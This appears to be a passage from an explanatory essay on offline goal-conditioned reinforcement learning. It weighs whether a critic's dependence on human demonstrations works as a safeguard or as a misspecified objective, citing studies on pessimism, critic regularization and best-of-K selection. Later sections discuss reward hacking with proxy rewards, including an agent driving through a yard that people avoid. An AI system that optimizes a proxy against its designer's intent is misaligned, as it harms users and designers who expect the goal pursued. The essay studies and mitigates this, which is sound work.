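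Better ordering led to better navigation. Milikic and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to move toward a goal using a distance signal, then tested it with signals from different networks. With VLD, the policy reached the goal in 58.7% of episodes in one set of simulated homes and 76.2% in another, compared with 15.1% and 27.9% with VIP. The comparison somewhat favors VLD because the policy had trained on noise that imitated VLD's errors. On a real wheeled robot, the policy with VLD succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, while a method that learned vision and control together succeeded in 15.

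VLD also avoids the problem of the pause. Before training, Milikic and colleagues resample every video so that consecutive frames are about 25 centimeters apart. A six-second stop therefore adds no frames, and a slow walker produces as many as a fast one. Detours still add frames, because a walker who goes around by the bakery covers extra distance. The method also has no direct equivalent for the cup, where the hands stay in one place during both the useful work and the pause.

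## Safeguard or misspecification: two readings of the dependence

When a value estimate depends on what the people in the recordings did, a robot may wipe cups because those people wiped them, which could please its user or waste the user's time. Some regard this dependence as a safeguard, since an agent that judges actions by how people used them should behave much as people do. Others regard it as a misspecified goal, since the user asked for a result but the critic's scores also depend on how people behaved.

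### The case for a safeguard

The argument has three steps:

- The critic rates an action by what followed when people took it.
- Actions that people didn't take therefore get low scores.
- An agent that maximizes the score therefore stays close to what people did.

The safeguard reading rests on a well-founded worry that an agent will pick actions its critic overrates. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues retrained critics on fresh data to evaluate a series of policies, the critics' errors grew as the policies moved away from the recorded behavior. Estimating behavior values avoids this problem because the critic only has to predict the results of the policy that collected the data. Agents that took a single improvement step on those values usually needed a weaker penalty for straying from the data than agents that took many steps, and their performance depended less on the penalty's exact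 strength.

Behavior values also tend to underestimate the improved policy's returns. If they are exact, the improved policy does at least as well as they predict. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four D4RL datasets. The one-step estimates were below the actual returns on all four, whereas CQL, a method designed to underestimate returns, overestimated them on two.

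The most striking evidence for a safeguard comes from agents that learned from wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recorded data, many of them with rewards that were all zero, random or reversed. On several datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents with wrong rewards often did better than both the recorded behavior and an agent trained to imitate it. They also kept the robot upright for longer.

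This happens because these learning methods are pessimistic, meaning they penalize actions that might lead outside the recorded states. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives while staying within the data. The Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the agent can stay within the data only by staying upright. If every policy that stays within the data does well, the choice of reward has little effect on performance.

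The protection was weaker when the data allowed many ways of staying within it. The HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly, and agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than an imitator. Li and colleagues also warn that the data may be biased against the user's intention, in which case even the right reward won't produce the right behavior.

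In the two-road network, both roads are in the data, so an agent that stays within the data can take either one, and its choice depends on the values. A contrastive critic also lacks the pessimism that these results rely on, so researchers have to add it, as Huang and colleagues did in CauCRL.

### Where the pull toward the data comes from

A contrastive critic has no mechanism that gives unfamiliar actions low scores. The training loss doesn't determine the score of an untried action, and an action's rarity doesn't lower its value under the policy that collected the data.

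Suppose one traveler in a thousand leaves A by driving straight across a field and reaches G in one step. Crossing the field then has a behavior value of 1, compared with 0.81 for taking the long road, so an agent that follows an ideal critic crosses the field every time.

Eysenbach and colleagues show what a method needs if it is to favor familiar actions. They study *critic regularization*, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the learned policy picks and raises those of recorded actions. With their version of the penalty at a strength of 1, training becomes a classification task in which recorded actions are the positive examples and the policy's own actions are the negatives. If π is the learned policy, the best estimate is then

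Q(s, a) = TD target × β(a | s) / π(a | s).

The TD target averages over the next actions of the learned policy, but the ratio β/π in each next estimate reweights that average so that it equals the average over the behavior policy. Repeating the update therefore leads to

Q(s, a) = Q^β(s, a) × β(a | s) / π(a | s).

So although the method is meant to evaluate the learned policy, it ends up with behavior values multiplied by a ratio. A policy that maximizes the average logarithm of this estimate maximizes the average of

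log Q^β(s, a) + log β(a | s) − log π(a | s).

This is also the objective of one-step improvement with a penalty for departing from the behavior policy. Maximizing it gives each action a probability proportional to β(a | s) × Q^β(s, a), which is the formula for perfect goal-conditioned cloning. The weights are 0.001 × 1 for the field, about 0.09 for the short road and about 0.40 for the long road, so the agent crosses the field on 0.2% of trips. If nobody had crossed the field, that probability would be zero.

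The equivalence requires a finite set of states and actions, positive rewards, exact TD targets and a cross-entropy loss for the critic. The learned policy must also take only actions that the behavior policy β sometimes takes. A related result covers weaker penalties. In the version for goals, which builds on C-learning, β is averaged over all the collectors' goals, so an agent heading for G can treat an action as familiar even if the collectors took it only on the way to D.

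In small grid worlds that met the conditions, the two regularized methods learned the same policies. When the data consisted of one successful trajectory, both copied it, while the unregularized method overestimated the value of untried actions and took them. In another grid, both regularized methods learned the same poor policy because the behavior values were misleading.

The theorem supports the safeguard argument less than it first seems to, because the caution about unfamiliar actions comes from log β, not from Q^β. A cloning term gives a contrastive agent a similar pull toward the data, but an agent that only maximizes the critic's score has no such pull.

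### Critics that recognize goals but misjudge actions

A trained network might give unfamiliar actions low scores even if the loss doesn't require it. Singh's July 2026 study tested this with *best-of-K selection*, in which a generator proposes K actions and the critic picks one. It compared four critics. The "raw" critic scores actions with the ordinary inner product, and the "cosine" critic uses the cosine. The "hybrid" critic gets additional TD training but still selects by cosine. TD-Q is a TD critic of the GCIQL type.

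On eight OGBench tasks, the raw and cosine critics scored a goal that followed a given state-action pair above a random goal in 96% to nearly 100% of comparisons (a retrieval AUC of 0.96–1.00). But their scores were only weakly related to how soon the goal followed. Kendall's τ between score and closeness in time was 0.22 to 0.27 for the raw critic on three mazes and slightly negative on a soccer task. For TD-Q it ranged from 0.49 to 0.79.

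This comparison mixes different goals, and a contrastive critic's scores also reflect how rare each goal is, so even an ideal critic would fall short of 1. A fairer test holds the state and goal fixed and compares only actions.

Singh first ran this test on a problem with known values. An agent's task is to land as close to a goal as possible with one move on a two-dimensional plane. All recorded moves lie within a disk of radius 0.4, and so does the best move in every test. The critic chooses among 256 candidate moves, 71% of which lie outside the disk. *Regret* is how much farther from the goal the chosen move lands than the best candidate would.

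| Selector | Average regret | Choices outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Q | 0.078 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Cosine | 0.644 | 60% |
| Hybrid | 0.856 | 78% |
| Raw | 0.978 | 94% |

The raw critic did worse than random choice and picked unfamiliar moves more often than chance, which is the opposite of what the safeguard argument predicts. As the number of candidates grew, the winning score rose but the true value of the chosen move fell. If 1% of candidates lie in a region that the critic wrongly rates above everything else, a single draw has a 1% chance of landing there, but 256 draws include at least one such candidate 92% of the time.

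Singh attributes the failure to estimation error, since an ideal contrastive critic ranks actions by their behavior value. The test problem is an imperfect example of this because the contrastive critics trained on the goal attached to each recorded move, not on the place where the move ended. Half of the recorded moves pointed toward the goal but had a random length, so even an ideal critic would learn which way to go but not how far. TD-Q had an advantage because its reward measured the remaining distance. Still, no move inside the disk can have a regret above 0.64, so the raw critic's average of 0.978 must come mainly from its choices outside the data.

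The second test used PointMaze, with 64 candidates per choice drawn from a model that imitates the recorded behavior. Three separately trained GCIQL networks served as the judge, and Singh kept the 688 cases in which they could distinguish the candidates. Agreement with the judge's ranking was 0.90 for TD-Q, 0.41 for the raw critic and 0.23 for cosine. TD-Q's score benefits from learning in the same way as the judge. The judge is also trained to estimate optimal values, so a critic with perfect behavior values would score lower wherever behavior values and optimal values rank the candidates differently.

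To separate the effect of training from that of the network, Singh trained both network types with both objectives. TD training raised the raw contrastive critic's result from 0.41 to 0.70 without changing the type of network. Giving that critic TD-Q's more flexible network instead raised the result only to 0.46.

The differences were much smaller when the simulated agent carried out the one chosen action and then followed the same policy regardless of which critic had chosen it. Compared with a random candidate, TD-Q's choice raised the discounted return by 0.012 and the raw critic's by 0.007, a difference within the margin of error. In two other mazes, no critic's choices differed measurably from random ones. One action out of as many as 300 may have little effect. The study doesn't test what happens when the critic chooses every action.

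An agent that takes only familiar actions can also combine them into an unfamiliar sequence. Suppose a route requires 20 choices and, at each one, a tenth of the people took the agent's preferred action. Every action is in the data, but if the choices were independent, only one person in 10²⁰ would have followed the whole route.

### The case for a misstated goal

The opposing argument also has three steps:

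- The designer wants the agent to reach the goal as well as it can.
- The critic rates actions by how often the demonstrators went on to reach the goal.
- An agent that maximizes the score therefore does something other than what the designer wants.

The travelers who turned off at B in the two-road network show why this objection is serious. They did not object to the last stretch to G, so their choice is not evidence that the short road is unsafe, impolite to use or in poor condition. An agent that avoids the short road because of their choice gains no protection.

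A designer might reply that they want the agent to reach the goal as people do, without having to list every custom people follow. The wiped cup is a plausible example, because someone who asks for a cup on the shelf may assume it will be clean. If so, the premise that the designer wants only the goal is false, and some dependence on human behavior is welcome.

But behavior values express this wish poorly. Suppose the short road runs through a private yard. Ninety-nine travelers in a hundred avoid it out of courtesy, and the few who use it all go on to G. Its behavior value is then 0.90, and the agent drives through the yard. Because the value is conditional on taking the road, it leaves out how rarely people take it, which is the evidence of a custom. An agent that follows behavior values can therefore reject a good route because of where other people were going, and take one that people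 deliberately avoid.

The same low value late in a journey is more useful if travelers turn off at B because the gate to G is usually shut, rather than because they are going to D. It is then a fair warning to an agent that will have to pass through the gate.

How much harm the wrong objective does is a separate question. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* relative to a base policy. A proxy reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true reward if the two correlate in the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets, so a mediocre result that is still better than the base policy's doesn't count.

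By this measure, the agent that takes the long road does better than the average traveler but slightly worse than the average traveler bound for G. The main drawback of an ideal behavior critic is that the agent misses improvements it could have made.

The harm can be greater when the demonstrators had information the agent lacks, as in the windy corridor. There the critic was also wrong about what the agent's actions would do, so "misspecified goal" doesn't quite describe the failure.

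Designers may also knowingly accept behavior values to avoid the errors that TD methods accumulate over long routes. Myers and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods often outperform Q-learning, and they consider it an open question whether the accumulated TD error or the error from using behavior values does more harm.

### A constraint that can be measured and adjusted

A designer who wants an agent to stay close to human conduct can specify that separately from the goal, by adding a penalty for departing from the recorded behavior and choosing its weight. Behavior values don't give the designer this control, because their effect depends on the discount factor, the goal and the share of travelers who were going there.

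Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This can detect an unfamiliar route made of familiar actions, which comparing actions one at a time may miss. They use the chi-squared divergence as a penalty. For a single choice, it is 1 if the agent always takes an action that people took half the time, 99 if people took it one time in a hundred, and infinite if they never did. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when the penalty is strong enough. In simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and language model training, this penalty led to better true reward than the usual penalty on actions.

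The right penalty strength depends on how far the designer trusts the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) optimizes the policy for the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. The weight of the penalty relative to the proxy is then √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 1.73 at r = 0.5. The guarantee covers only policies that stay where the base policy goes, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be elsewhere.

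An explicit constraint needs tuning, and a bad setting can greatly reduce performance. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, TD3+BC averaged 66.6 when the permitted movement away from the data was small and 19.3 when it was largest. Designers also can't tell from the setting how far the agent actually moves, so they have to measure the distance for the policy they plan to use. In Choi and colleagues' chains of four actors, the first stayed close to the recorded actions, while the last, which controls the robot, moved farther away.

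Too strong a pull toward the recorded actions keeps the agent from better ones, as the cloning term does, but a pull that is too weak can damage a TD critic as well as the policy. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound on the critic's training error that grows with the squared distance between the agent's actions and the recorded ones.

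The reference for the penalty can be flawed too, because designers rarely know the demonstrators' exact probabilities and train an imitator to estimate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that a penalty toward an ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only actions the demonstrator is known never to take. A pessimistic imitator also rules out actions the demonstrator *might* never take, which makes the constraint at least as tight as one based on the real demonstrator. But it may rule out everything, so the agent has to be able to ask for help.

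### When each reading is right

The table shows how often an agent heading for G would take the short road under three objectives. The first uses only ideal behavior values. The second multiplies them by β, as in the equivalence theorem. The third multiplies β by the TD values of an agent that always continues from B to G.

| Situation | Behavior values only | β × behavior values | β × agent's own values | Better road |
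|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most travelers at B are going to D | 0% | 18% | 53% | Short |
| The gate beyond B is open one day in five | 0% | 18% | 53% | Long |
| The short road crosses a yard that 99% of travelers avoid | 100% | 1% | 1% | Long, if the user cares about the yard |

No objective does best in every row. The agent's own values help when travelers had other destinations, but they hurt when the gate is usually shut, because "finish" worked every time someone tried it. Only the objectives that include β steer the agent away from the yard. A designer who knows that the short road is acceptable can give β less weight, which would bring the 53% in the first row closer to 100%.

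The dependence on the behavior policy works as a safeguard under these conditions:

- A penalty, or a generator that proposes only familiar actions, keeps the agent from actions that the critic can't judge.
- Whatever stopped the demonstrators from reaching the goal would stop the agent too.
- The user would accept what the demonstrators did, including the parts that the goal doesn't mention.
- The demonstrators had no important information that the agent lacks.

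The value estimate's dependence on the data-collecting policy is a misspecification if the user cares only about the result and the demonstrators were pursuing other goals, made mistakes that the agent wouldn't make, or spent time on things that the user doesn't need. Even then, the dependence affects the agent's behavior only if it changes which action scores highest.

Designers can test part of this before they deploy an agent. Li and colleagues propose training agents with deliberately wrong rewards, then dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst agent's. If the best possible return is 100, the ratio is 10 when the worst agent gets 90 and 2 when it gets 50. A high ratio means that pessimism and the choice of data produce good behavior whatever the reward, while a low ratio means that the agent's behavior depends on the reward or the critic being right.
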